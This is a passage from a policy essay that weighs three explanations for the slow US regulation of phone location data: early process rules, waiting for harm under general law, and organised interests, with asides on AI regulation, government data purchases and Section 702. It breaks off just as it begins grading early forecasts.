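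They also compare Lofgren's letter with statements that played down the dangers of tobacco and fossil fuels. The comparison is weaker than the similar wording suggests, because by 1965, the date of their tobacco example, the US Surgeon General had already reported that smoking caused lung cancer. Pointing out that evidence is missing, as Lofgren did, is different from denying evidence that exists, even if both lead to delay.

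Their main proposal, which does not depend on that comparison, is to adopt process rules straight away. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI systems, while process rules limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They concede that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 aims for such rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

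Supporters of early rules also expect compulsory records to change companies' behaviour. Lawyers now advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, since a court may later see the document. If every developer had to keep such records, none could protect itself by staying silent, and courts could compare a developer's precautions with those of its competitors.

SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule. The argument supports its requirement for safety plans much better than its ban on releasing dangerous models, which was a substantive rule.

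The carriers' record supports the claim that companies hold the evidence. The public learned from journalists, not from the carriers, how the carriers sold locations. But the record is also a reason not to rely on paperwork, since neither T-Mobile's risk assessments nor AT&T's consent records exposed the abuse. Of the 15 aims, independent assessment would probably have helped most, if the assessors had asked customers whether they had really consented.

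### Aiming at the wrong target

Critics often object that early rules regulate the wrong thing. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts AI among the technologies whose names each cover many different activities. Rules written for the name can burden harmless activities and miss dangerous ones, and small technical changes can put an activity outside the rules. Researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research by making such changes.

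The location case is awkward for those who favour early rules, because Congress acted early. It passed a consent law in 1999, years before the trade in location data grew, but the law left "location" undefined and did not cover apps. So an early rule can fail if nobody updates or enforces it.

Casper and colleagues answer that a poorly targeted process rule does little damage. They accept that a model's cost is a poor measure of its danger, but argue that a wrong threshold only makes some companies fill in unnecessary forms. They add that the largest developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome steps, such as risk assessments. This answers the complaint that a rule covers too much, but it does not help when a rule covers too little. A reporting duty for carriers in 2002, for example, would have produced no records about the apps that came later.

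Hartzog would regulate conduct rather than a type of company. He wants a duty of loyalty for anyone entrusted with people's data, rules on how companies design products, defaults that limit collection, and bans on collecting some data. Rules like these could have covered a weather app as easily as a phone company. But they are substantive, so they need the justification that Collingridge thought was missing early on.

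Hartzog therefore disagrees with Casper and colleagues, who would begin by making companies disclose more. Hartzog thinks that disclosure to a public that no longer reacts only helps to justify what companies are doing. The carriers' case supports Casper and colleagues on this point, since press reports ended the sales.

### Which forecasts to act on

A legislature that accepts the advice to act early must still decide which of many forecasts to believe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, call estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. They oppose basing policy on such estimates.

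Casper and colleagues reply that their rules do not depend on any particular forecast, since registration and incident reports are useful whichever harm turns out to be real. Others worry that these rules would lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but only if the information persuades policymakers that more is needed. Their reply works for rules that impose little burden, but it helps less with sudden, irreversible harms, because the first incident report might come too late.

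Genetic engineering is an example of early action on an uncertain forecast. In the early 1970s, some experts feared that experiments combining DNA from different organisms might create something catastrophic. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how research stopped while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, though nobody can be sure whether that was because of the precautions or luck. The pause was practical because the researchers were few, knew one another and relied largely on public funding. Phone location data was similar in one respect in 2002, because a few national carriers held most of it and they all needed licences from the FCC.

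## The view that law should wait for harm and rely on general rules

Critics of early regulation think that few precautions are lifted as easily as the pause in DNA research was, and that most rules remain after the fears that prompted them have faded. So they regret the slow American response to location tracking less. Nobody in 2000 knew what phones would become, and the law already had remedies for fraud, broken contracts and careless injury, whatever tool the wrongdoer used. On this view, legislators should wait until a technology has demonstrably hurt people, then check whether existing law covers the harm before writing new law.

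Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes a full case for this position in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He builds on the work of Adam Thierer, then a policy analyst at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and Maureen Ohlhausen, then an FTC commissioner. Dickinson writes mainly about AI and does not discuss location data, but Thierer and Ohlhausen commented on phone tracking while the location-data trade was growing.

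### Dickinson's case against laws for particular technologies

Dickinson begins with a cycle he traces back to the printing press, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church called printing a "divine art" before it began banning books. In the 1950s, panic that comic books caused delinquency led to Senate hearings, and publishers censored themselves to avoid regulation.

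Elevators are one of Dickinson's most detailed examples. After an accident, courts asked whether the owner had taken reasonable care, as they would have for any other hazard, but legislatures also wrote special rules. Many states banned anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet a minute, or just over two miles an hour. New York barred women from the job before 7 a.m., and some women complained that the real aim was to give the work to men. But the example also counts against Dickinson, because early elevators did kill people and some of the special statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors.

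Dickinson next argues that lawmakers lack the knowledge to write such rules well. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that the knowledge a society relies on is scattered among individuals, who often cannot put it into words. A legislature regulating driverless cars would need to know both how well the sensors work and how much risk people in each place would accept for convenience. Dickinson notes that scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good for people, after a century of interest in the question. He therefore sees little hope of writing wise rules for generative AI, and a law based on a guess would punish anyone who did not conform to it.

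Ohlhausen, herself a regulator, had made a similar argument in *The Procrustean Problem with Prescriptive Regulation* (2014). An agency that writes rules in advance, like the FCC, must understand a whole industry and where it is heading. It has to collect that knowledge from many firms, and the knowledge is soon outdated. An agency that mainly brings cases, like the FTC, needs to understand only the parties in front of it, who hold most of the evidence. Its decision binds only those parties, so a mistake does less damage. She called the attitude she wanted from officials "regulatory humility".

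However, humility does not require waiting. According to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, which also starts from Hayek, humility does not mean being timid or holding out for certainty. An official who waits is also relying on a guess, namely that the harm will be small or easy to repair.

Dickinson's remaining objections concern what happens once a rule exists. Compliance costs burden small firms most. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there. Large firms can also shape rules in their favour. And agencies struggle to update their rules, because for each change they must carry out new analysis, take public comment and defend against lawsuits.

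Statutes age badly too. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to stop hackers. Ten years later it extended the law to practically every computer on the internet, and prosecutors could then argue that an employee committed a crime by breaking an employer's rules on computer use. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021.

Dickinson therefore prefers broad standards, such as "reasonable care", which courts can apply to facts that nobody foresaw. The carriers' history supports this preference only in part. The D.C. Circuit could still apply the undefined word "location" a quarter-century after Congress wrote it. But the FCC's "reasonable measures" standard was just as broad, and it did not make the carriers verify consent.

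### The general laws available

Dickinson expects courts to punish harmful uses of new technology with old law. If a chatbot falsely reports that a mayor went to prison for bribery, the company's liability for defamation depends on whether it was at fault in publishing the statement, even though no human wrote it. If a driverless car crashes and nobody can explain why, a court can apply *res ipsa loquitur*, which presumes carelessness when such accidents normally happen only through carelessness. The company must then show that it took proper care.

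Several general laws could apply to the misuse of location data, but each fits a covert sale badly.

| Law | What it requires | Difficulty with a covert sale |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A false statement that the victim relied on and lost money by | The broker says nothing to the phone's owner |
| Contract | A broken promise | The owner has an agreement with the carrier or app, not the broker |
| Negligence | Carelessness that causes harm, usually physical | The sale itself injures nobody physically |
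| Privacy torts | A highly offensive intrusion, or publicity given to private facts | The owner may have tapped "allow", and a sale to one buyer is not publicity |
| FTC Act | Deception, or substantial injury that people could not avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | Only the FTC can enforce it |

General law worked better against people who misused the data directly. Cory Hutcheson, the sheriff who used irrelevant paperwork to track phones, went to prison under ordinary criminal law, without a location-specific statute.

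### What Thierer and Ohlhausen said about phone tracking

Thierer's slogan, "permissionless innovation", means that governments should allow experiments by default and deal with problems if they develop (*Permissionless Innovation*, 2016). He accepts that precaution is sometimes necessary, but puts the burden of proof on those who want it and asks them for evidence of actual harm.

In 2008, on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he predicted that phone location would become "America's next great technopanic", his word for an exaggerated public fear of a technology. He argued that nobody had to buy these phones, that the industry had privacy guidelines, and that companies would suffer if they ignored their customers' wishes. His main example was Loopt, an app that showed friends where each other were. Both friends had to agree, and Loopt kept only their most recent positions.

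Loopt was a poor guide to the trade in location data that followed. Customers who dislike what they see an app doing can stop using it, but they could not put the same pressure on a broker such as Mobilewalla, which had no dealings with them.

Thierer returned to the subject after researchers found a file of stored locations on iPhones. In *The iPhone Privacy Techno-Panic* (2011), he wrote that regulators should step in only when companies broke their promises or deceived people. He added that if disclosing data caused serious harm, the FTC could act or the victims could sue. He thought the harm from location-based advertising was unclear, since a passer-by might welcome an offer of free ice cream.

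Government access worried Thierer more, and he urged Congress to make it harder for police to obtain phone records. He treated this as a separate problem from advertising, but systems such as Webloc have since merged the two. Limits on the commercial trade would therefore also have limited the government surveillance he feared.

Ohlhausen's test case was Nomi Technologies, a start-up that followed shoppers through stores by detecting their phones' Wi-Fi signals. Nomi promised in its privacy policy that people could opt out on its website or in the stores, but the stores offered no way to do so. The FTC (2015) alleged that this was deceptive, and Nomi settled.

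Ohlhausen wrote in a *Dissenting Statement* (2015) that Nomi had no obligation to offer an opt-out, that the one on its website was open to everyone, and that there was no evidence that the false promise had harmed anyone. She feared that the case would encourage companies to do the bare minimum on privacy.

Her objection also exposes a weakness in the general law she favoured. If the FTC can act only on a false promise, a company that tracks people silently is safer from enforcement than one that offers them a partial choice. The agency can also act against unfair practices, but only if they cause substantial injury, and Ohlhausen did not count emotional or subjective harm. She later qualified this view. According to MediaPost, she warned as acting FTC chair that notice and an opt-out may not protect people from companies that assemble harmless details into a "potentially sensitive mosaic".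 A location history combines details in this way.

### What an early rule might have stopped

Some early proposals could have obstructed services that people now value. EPIC demanded consent specific to each recipient and purpose. This would have fitted awkwardly with ride-hailing, because the app does not know which driver will receive a passenger's location until she books. It would probably also have reduced the number of people contributing to live traffic maps, which pool the movements of many phones. Regulators could have amended such a rule to allow for both services, but Dickinson would doubt they would have done so quickly.

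Other losses look less likely. A privacy rule under the 1999 Act would presumably have kept the Act's exception for emergency calls. A phone can calculate its own position for navigation without sending it to anyone. A ban on selling location histories would have left emergency location, navigation and ride-hailing working, though some free apps would have lost income.

Dickinson would answer that nobody can list everything a ban would have prevented, because nobody got to build it. He gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration. If it approves a dangerous drug, the public blames it, but patients who die waiting for a good one go largely unnoticed. Officials therefore become too cautious.

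With location data, by contrast, the benefits are easier to see than the harms. Users see the benefits every day in maps, rides and free apps, but they rarely find out that a broker has sold their movements. A legislature that waits for visible harm is therefore likely to underestimate the harm.

### Suing over a sale the victim never sees

General law also depends on someone bringing a case. To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

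A case against Apple soon tested Thierer's confidence in private lawsuits. iPhone users sued Apple and eight advertising and analytics companies over the data that apps collected about them. In September 2011 Judge Lucy Koh dismissed the case because the users had not alleged a concrete injury, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011). They tried again, arguing that they had paid too much for their phones and that the data collection had used up battery life, storage and bandwidth. These arguments were enough for the case to survive the next motion to dismiss, according to another law firm, Mintz (2013). The users also claimed that Apple collected locations even when they had switched Location Services off.

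Koh ended the case in November 2013 with her ruling in *In re iPhone Application Litigation*. None of the users had read Apple's privacy policies before getting their phones, so they could not show that false promises had led them to overpay. An Apple employee had told one of them that she could turn off location services, but a software bug made this partly untrue. She had already bought the phone, however, according to a case summary by Quimbee, a study service for law students. Goldman (2013), in *Privacy Plaintiffs Lose Because They Didn’t Rely on Apple’s Privacy Representations*, was baffled that the case could fail on standing after years of litigation.

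Requiring reliance on a false statement makes sense in a fraud case, because the wrong is misleading someone. The same requirement excludes nearly everyone whose phone is tracked, since few people read privacy policies.

The Supreme Court tightened the law on standing by five votes to four in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had flagged people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their names resembled names on a government list. The Court allowed 1,853 members of the class to claim damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. It turned away the other 6,332, whose files contained the same alerts, because TransUnion had not sent those files to anyone. There was also no evidence that these people knew about the alerts. The Court held that an injury need not be financial but must closely resemble a harm that courts have traditionally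 recognised, such as damage to reputation or the disclosure of private information.

Someone whose location history a broker has sold is in a better position than the 6,332 class members in *TransUnion*, because her data did reach a third party. But she would have to find out about the sale and prove it. Even if a stalker uses the data to find her, she may not be able to show which of several companies supplied it. If the broker has collected her movements but not yet sold them, *TransUnion* may bar her from claiming damages.

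### How defenders of general law can reply

One possible reply is to accept this result. Dickinson holds that a person who cannot prove that someone wronged her has no legal claim, and he prefers private insurance for losses that are nobody's fault. Insurance works for car accidents, but it cannot make a clinic visit private again.

Judges can also adapt the rules of proof, as they did with *res ipsa loquitur*, but that doctrine starts from an accident the victim has noticed. In the case that established it, a barrel of flour fell on a pedestrian, who knew he was hurt and where the barrel had come from. State courts may offer another way around *TransUnion*, since the federal standing rule does not bind them. Even there, people cannot sue over a sale they have not heard about.

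Public enforcement is a better answer. The FTC can demand a company's records and does not need an injured customer to come forward. It brought its cases against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla under a general statute from 1914, so general law did eventually reach the brokers. That supports Ohlhausen's model, although her insistence on concrete injury could have ruled out parts of those cases. Because both companies settled, no court decided whether selling a person's movements is an injury in itself.

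Dickinson now makes the same case for patience with AI. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), he and Kevin Frazier argue that the best policy "emerges from learned experience" and that lawmakers are cutting the learning period short. But lawmakers can learn only from harms that come to light. A car crash or a libel leaves a victim with a reason to complain, whereas journalists had to reveal how carriers' location data reached bounty hunters. Waiting is therefore more defensible for driverless cars than for hidden uses of data, unless companies must disclose those uses.

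## The view that interests, not lack of foresight, blocked the rules

Journalists exposed the sale of phone locations in 2018, and at the end of 2026 Congress had still not passed a general law against it. People who hold the third explanation for the delay doubt that better forecasts would have changed this. They think enough people knew what was happening, but the companies that gained from the trade were organised, unlike the people who lost, and the government was itself a customer.

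*Enemies Are Exploiting Unregulated Data Broker Location Data* (2026), a post on the technology policy blog Techdirt, states this view bluntly. It blames the lack of a federal privacy law on industry lobbying, which has supposedly left Congress "too corrupt to do its job", and on a government that exploits the data. These causes are separate, because industry lobbyists and the agencies that buy the data could each obstruct a rule without the other.

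### Why millions of small losses go unopposed

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group often defeats a large one that has more at stake in total. When a law benefits a group, each member gains whether or not she helped to win it. In a large group, one person's help makes almost no difference, so a self-interested member leaves the work to others. If most members reason this way, the group never organises, even though all would be better off if it did.

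Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 million phone owners each lose $3 a year from the sale of their locations, while ten brokers each make $10 million. The owners lose $300 million and the brokers gain $100 million, so a ban would leave people better off by $200 million overall. Suppose also that a $1 million campaign by either side can shift the chance of a ban by 20 percentage points.

For a single broker, raising the chance of keeping $10 million by 20 points is worth $2 million, so the broker would pay for the whole campaign alone if necessary. For the phone owners together, the same shift is worth $60 million, but each owner's share is only 60 cents. An owner who gives a dollar pays for a millionth of the campaign and improves her own prospects by less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. She would also have to spend more than $3 worth of time finding out that the sales were happening.

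Olson thought large groups could overcome this problem by compelling people to join, as some trade unions do, or by offering benefits only to members, such as cheap insurance. His argument assumes self-interest, which describes firms better than citizens. Many people donate to privacy groups with no prospect of gaining as much as they give.

### How American privacy law came to rely on consent

Nicole Ozer, a civil liberties lawyer, argues in *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law* (2025) that the decisive defeat for limits on data collection came in the 1970s, long before anyone sold phone locations. She says Americans nearly got laws limiting what companies and governments could collect, but instead got "notice and choice", under which an organisation may collect almost anything if it tells people and they agree.

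Around 1970, limits on data collection had serious support. The law professor Arthur Miller told a 1968 symposium that there were some kinds of sensitive data "we just shouldn't collect". In November 1972, California's voters added a right to privacy to the state constitution, with 62.9% in favor. The right applied to businesses as well as the government, and anyone who invaded someone's privacy had to show a compelling need.

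Privacy had organised backers at the time. Civil rights and anti-war groups knew that the FBI was watching them. The economist Richard Ruggles observed in 1968 that some wealthy people also disliked reporting their finances and employment practices to the government. Ozer argues that this alliance broke up as civil rights groups turned to economic demands that threatened the wealthy and politicians campaigned on law and order.

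In 1973 a federal advisory committee proposed "fair information" principles that would make record-keeping more open but generally would not limit data collection. The committee wanted the principles to bind businesses as well as government. But in the Privacy Act of 1974, Congress and the Ford White House settled on rules for federal agencies alone and left the question of rules for business to a second commission. Its seven members were mostly elected officials and people with business ties. In 1977 they called the cost to business the "most compelling competing interest" and, in Ozer's judgement, recommended no meaningful protections against companies.

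The carriers' opt-in rule and the permission screens on phones both belong to this tradition, which allows a sale once somebody has tapped "agree".

Ozer's history fits Olson's argument, since privacy did best when it was supported by groups with their own reasons to fight. But she attributes much of the change to ideas, especially those of Alan Westin, a scholar who came to favour procedural safeguards over limits on collection. No transcripts of the 1973 committee's final meetings are available to show why it chose the weaker approach. Its chairman, the engineer Willis Ware, later said he had steered it towards solutions that could "be accepted by the real world". He may have been giving way to interests that never had to lobby him, or he may have thought the principles were sensible.

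California's experience also shows that passing a strong law is not enough. In 1994 the state's supreme court made privacy claims under the state constitution much harder to win, and brokers have since traded Californians' location data as they have everyone else's.

### What the government buys

The fullest official account of government purchases is a January 2022 report from outside advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2022), which oversees the 18 US intelligence agencies. ODNI released a declassified version more than 16 months later, on 9 June 2023, according to AlterNet's *'Commercially available data' creates 'dual-edged sword for US government agencies'*.

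The advisers found that the agencies were buying a great deal of data but did not know how much. Earlier attempts to list the purchases from procurement records had failed, so the advisers' first recommendation was that the agencies find out what they were acquiring.

The agencies' rules favoured buying. They classed anything available to the public "by subscription or purchase" as public information, which put a file of phone locations in the same category as a newspaper. Agencies generally had to choose the least intrusive method that would work, and the CIA's rules ranked public sources among the least intrusive. But the advisers pointed out that buying a file on many people could invade privacy more than targeting one suspect. They also noted that nobody would have let the government "compel billions of people to carry location tracking devices", but the spread of phones had led to the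 same result without the government's involvement.

The agencies believed that giving up the data would put them at a significant disadvantage against foreign rivals, who could buy the same files. Location data could also help them confirm that a surveillance target was outside the United States, as the law required, or show how people moved after a natural disaster.

Reporters and officials have revealed some of the purchases. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026). In September 2020 the command paid Anomaly Six $590,000 for a year of its data feed, according to The Intercept. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it was funding another agency's purchases of smartphone location data from around the world. It said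 it kept the American data separate and had allowed staff to search it five times in two and a half years.

Immigration agencies use such data too. *The Government Uses Targeted Advertising to Track Your Location* (Cohen and Hongo, 2026) describes a document in which Customs and Border Protection acknowledged tracking phones with location data from the advertising system. In July 2026, Techdirt covered a leaked list of the tools available to staff across Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The list included locations harvested from smartphones.

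The FBI appears to have resumed buying location data. In March 2023 Christopher Wray, then its director, told senators that the bureau had bought advertising-based location data for a pilot project that was no longer active. In March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked Wray's successor, Kash Patel, to promise not to buy Americans' locations. Patel did not promise this, and replied that the FBI did buy commercially available information and that it had produced "some valuable intelligence", as quoted in Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026).

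Agencies have also tried to buy data more efficiently. The Intercept (2025) reported that ODNI was planning a single portal where agencies could get commercial data, including phone locations. In the current U.S. Congress, a House intelligence bill would require defence intelligence agencies to avoid duplicate purchases.

ODNI published its first public report on the agencies' purchases in September 2026, with figures on sensitive data and some of the spending. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) argues that the report widened the gap between the agencies and federal law enforcement, which discloses much less.

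### The argument that buying is not searching

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's cell tower records. According to Just Security, agencies say the ruling covers only records they compel a company to produce. On that reading, buying the same information from a willing company is not a search.

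The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 leaves a similar gap. It generally bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it lets them give those records to other businesses. A broker that is not a communications company can then sell the records to a government agency without that process.

The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for purchases. ODNI's advisers took no view on whether it was right, but they listed several arguments that might support it:

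- Some commercial data, such as topographical maps, does not touch anyone's privacy. This is true but does not help with phone locations.
- Some data may fall outside *Carpenter*, so that the third-party doctrine still applies. That depends on how far courts extend the ruling.
- Intelligence work may serve a "special need" that *Carpenter* did not address. This would not cover an ordinary criminal investigation.
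- The seller and the phone's owner may share an interest in the data, so the seller can consent alone, as one housemate can let the police in while the other is out.

The comparison with housemates is strained because they know that either of them may open the door, while a phone's owner has usually never heard of the broker and so cannot object to the sale.

As of March 2026, no court had tested the FBI's claim that it needs no warrant, according to Techdirt. The *Chatrie* ruling that June did not settle the question, because the police in that case had demanded the records rather than buying them. A test case may be slow to arrive, since a defendant can challenge a purchase only if he learns that it helped investigators find him.

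### The bill to close the loophole

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Biden White House opposed the bill, but the House passed it with bipartisan support in April 2024. The Senate did not take it up, as Just Security recounts.

Under the bill, brokers would have lost their federal customers but could still have sold to advertisers, retailers and hedge funds, so the agencies had more to lose. The bill's failure is therefore better evidence that the government protected its own access to the data than that the industry blocked it, although many bills die in the Senate without pressure from either.

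In the same month, Congress did pass the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which barred brokers from selling precise locations and other sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The House had approved it with no votes against. Congress thus agreed that location data was dangerous enough to keep from those governments, but did not stop its own government from buying it. The comparison is imperfect because the ban on foreign sales became law as part of a larger foreign aid package that many members wanted to pass.

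### The fight over Section 702

In 2026 privacy groups made the same demand in a dispute over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies also collect messages between those foreigners and Americans, and the FBI can search for the Americans' messages without a warrant.

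Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, so its supporters need a majority to keep it. This gave reformers leverage, even though Section 702 does not govern purchases of data from brokers, whose supporters need only prevent a new law.

Guariglia's *Keep Pushing* (2026) reports that in April, reformers from both parties held out for a warrant requirement and forced the House into a ten-day extension of Section 702. On 11 June the House rejected another extension by 198 votes to 218, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) blamed Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. EPIC wanted any renewal to require court orders for searches about Americans and to close the data broker loophole.

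But privacy was only part of the reason the law lapsed. Congress had seemed to be moving towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking Trump's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies said they would not renew the law while Pulte was his choice. Without that appointment, the warrant requirement might well have failed again, along with the demand about brokers.

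The lapse had little immediate effect. A special court had approved a year of collection in March, and the law lets that collection continue until the approval runs out on 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day.

After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, supporters of Section 702 hurried to renew it before the new members arrived. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also urged Congress to act quickly, warning that it would be "a very different 702" in 2027.

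The government defends Section 702 by saying that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. The FBI's searches for Americans' data have also fallen, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Opponents also organised. A coalition of 27 groups wrote to congressional leaders on 12 November, asking them to keep the renewal out of the defence bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). Jason Pye of the Due Process Institute called it "incomprehensible" that Congress might renew the law without banning purchases from brokers. Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

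In early December Section 702 was still lapsed. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include it.

Himes's urgency supports the interest view, because he expected the agencies to lose a separate vote in the new Congress. Attaching the renewal to a bill that members feel obliged to pass would avoid that vote. But the long stalemate shows that groups speaking for a scattered public can obstruct a powerful government interest, at least when a law has an expiry date.

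### When organised interests lose

The best-known defeat was over video rentals. In 1987 a Washington newspaper published a list of films rented by the household of Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork. The films were unremarkable, but Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act the next year. It barred video shops from revealing, without a customer's consent, what that customer had rented, and let customers sue for at least $2,500 if a shop did so.

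This is consistent with Olson's argument. Members of Congress rented films too, so they were among the people at risk. Video shops made their money from rentals and had little reason to fight for the right to disclose what customers rented. Netflix later had more at stake because it wanted customers to share their viewing on Facebook. It lobbied for an easier form of consent, and the law changed in 2013.

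But lawmakers do not always act when powerful people are affected. In 2019 the *New York Times* examined 50 billion location points from more than 12 million phones and tracked President Trump through a member of his Secret Service detail. Congress did not restrict the domestic trade in location data in response. By then, many firms depended on the data and government agencies were buying it.

The wireless trade association's request for rules in 2000 is harder to explain by interests. Carriers were the kind of small, well-funded group that Olson expected to get its way, yet their association asked for regulation and the FCC refused. The request is less surprising because the association had a commercial motive, and the refusal is less surprising because some carriers opposed the request. But in 2002 there was hardly any trade in phone locations to defend, and no sign that agencies were buying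 them. Interests therefore explain the inaction after 2018 better than they explain the FCC's original refusal.

An explanation that allows for both victories and defeats needs to predict when each will occur. On Olson's argument, organised interests should lose more often when they have little at stake, when they are divided, or when the people harmed are few and powerful. The political scientist James Q. Wilson added in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that a skilled politician or campaigner can use a scandal to win on behalf of a public that never organises.

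| Practice | What its beneficiaries stood to lose | Main pressure against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing video rentals | Very little | Lawmakers worried about their own records | Federal law in 1988 |
| Carriers' sales through aggregators | A sideline | Press reports and public anger | Sales ended in 2019 |
| Brokers' sales to foreign adversaries | Some foreign customers | Both parties in Congress | Federal law in 2024 |
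| Federal purchases of location data | A valued source of intelligence | Privacy groups and a House majority | No federal ban |
| Brokers' sales to advertisers | The main income of many firms | Privacy groups | No federal ban |

The pattern fits the interest view, but these are only five cases, and anyone who knows the results can easily find a matching interest. The new Congress will be a fairer test. If the view is right, members should find it easier to require warrants for Section 702 searches, where the March deadline gives them leverage, than to stop agencies buying location data. A federal ban on all sales of location data, passed without a new scandal, would be strong evidence against the view.

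## How much was foreseen, and how exactly

Supporters of early rules and people who blame lobbying disagree about why Congress did so little, but both assume that people saw the harm coming. Critics of early regulation reply that nobody in 2000 knew what phones would become. Five well-known forecasts from between 1998 and 2009 help settle this. It was easy to guess that a phone in constant contact with towers might reveal its owner's location, but a legislator also needed to know who would do the tracking, through what channel, and whom it would hurt.

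### The five forecasts

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the science-fiction writer David Brin was more interested in cameras than in phones. He imagined two cities with cameras in every public place. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, anybody can, and there are cameras inside the police stations too. According to a review, *The Transparent Society, David Brin*, he thought nobody could stop the technology, so people should learn to live with it openly.

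Roger Clarke, an Australian privacy consultant, presented *Person-Location and Person-Tracking* (Clarke 1999) to a meeting of the world's privacy commissioners in Hong Kong. The commissioners learned there that a technical standard for building location into mobile phones had reached an advanced draft without their knowledge. In his December 2000 revision, Clarke explained that a phone on standby keeps signalling to nearby towers. Networks would be able to place it within perhaps 100 metres, and a GPS chip would narrow that to a few metres. He expected companies to promote the technology as a way to reach accident victims and keep track of children, and then to use it for targeted advertising. He also expected that laws requiring police to get a warrant for older kinds of record would not cover the new ones.

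The FTC held its workshop on wireless technology that same month. *The Mobile Wireless Web, Data Services and Beyond* (Brown and Rich 2002) summarised it for the agency five months before the FCC refused to write location rules. Participants heard that a phone identified its nearest tower every ten minutes, or 144 times a day. That is not far from the average of 101 a day in the carrier records at issue in *Carpenter*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2018. Lorrie Cranor of AT&T's research laboratories said that carriers mostly did not keep these records yet, but that companies might find ways to profit from them. Evan Hendricks, editor of the newsletter *Privacy Times*, pointed out that the law restricted carriers but not the companies that received data from them.

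The geographers Jerome Dobson and Peter Fisher (2003) feared direct physical control. In *Geoslavery*, they used the title word to mean one person coercively or secretly monitoring and controlling where another person goes. A GPS receiver attached to or implanted in the victim would find her position, a radio would transmit it, and mapping software would plot it against streets and buildings. Potter (2003) reported in *Professor's technology may violate personal freedoms* that Dobson saw a threat to children and to women in abusive relationships. Dobson worried less about the United States than about countries with no tradition of personal freedom.

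The last forecast came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In *On Locational Privacy, and How to Avoid Losing it Forever*, Blumberg and Eckersley (2009) predicted that systems recording people's movements would become part of everyday life within ten years. They contrasted face-recognition cameras, an obvious threat, with tracking that arises as a "hidden side-effect" of useful services (quoted in Schneier on Security, *EFF on Locational Privacy*, 2009). On his web page *Locational privacy*, Blumberg also asked for laws that would make governments buy privacy-protecting systems and would uphold people's ownership of their location data. Apple's App Store had been open for a year when the paper appeared, so the paper partly described the present.

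| Forecast | Claim | Mechanism | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 1998 | Cameras will cover public places | Cameras run by the police or open to all | Let everyone watch, and watch the police too |
| Clarke, 1999–2000 | Companies and the state will follow people's movements | Phone networks, GPS, payment cards, implanted chips | Anonymous and pseudonymous services, privacy groups on standards bodies, bolder commissioners |
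| FTC workshop, 2000 | A phone will reveal its owner's location whenever it is on | Towers, GPS, and companies supplied by carriers | Opt-in consent, tracking off by default, regular deletion |
| Dobson and Fisher, 2003 | Some people will control where others go | A worn or implanted tracker and mapping software | Revised laws, with some help from stalking laws |
| Blumberg and Eckersley, 2009 | Records of movement will be part of daily life | Transit cards, road tolls, phones, location services | Cryptography that makes collection unnecessary |

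The workshop's remedies came from individual speakers. The FTC's own staff encouraged self-regulation.

### How they did

The grades below compare each forecast with the location trade around 2020. An answer that was true but too general to act on, such as "consumers", counts as partly right.

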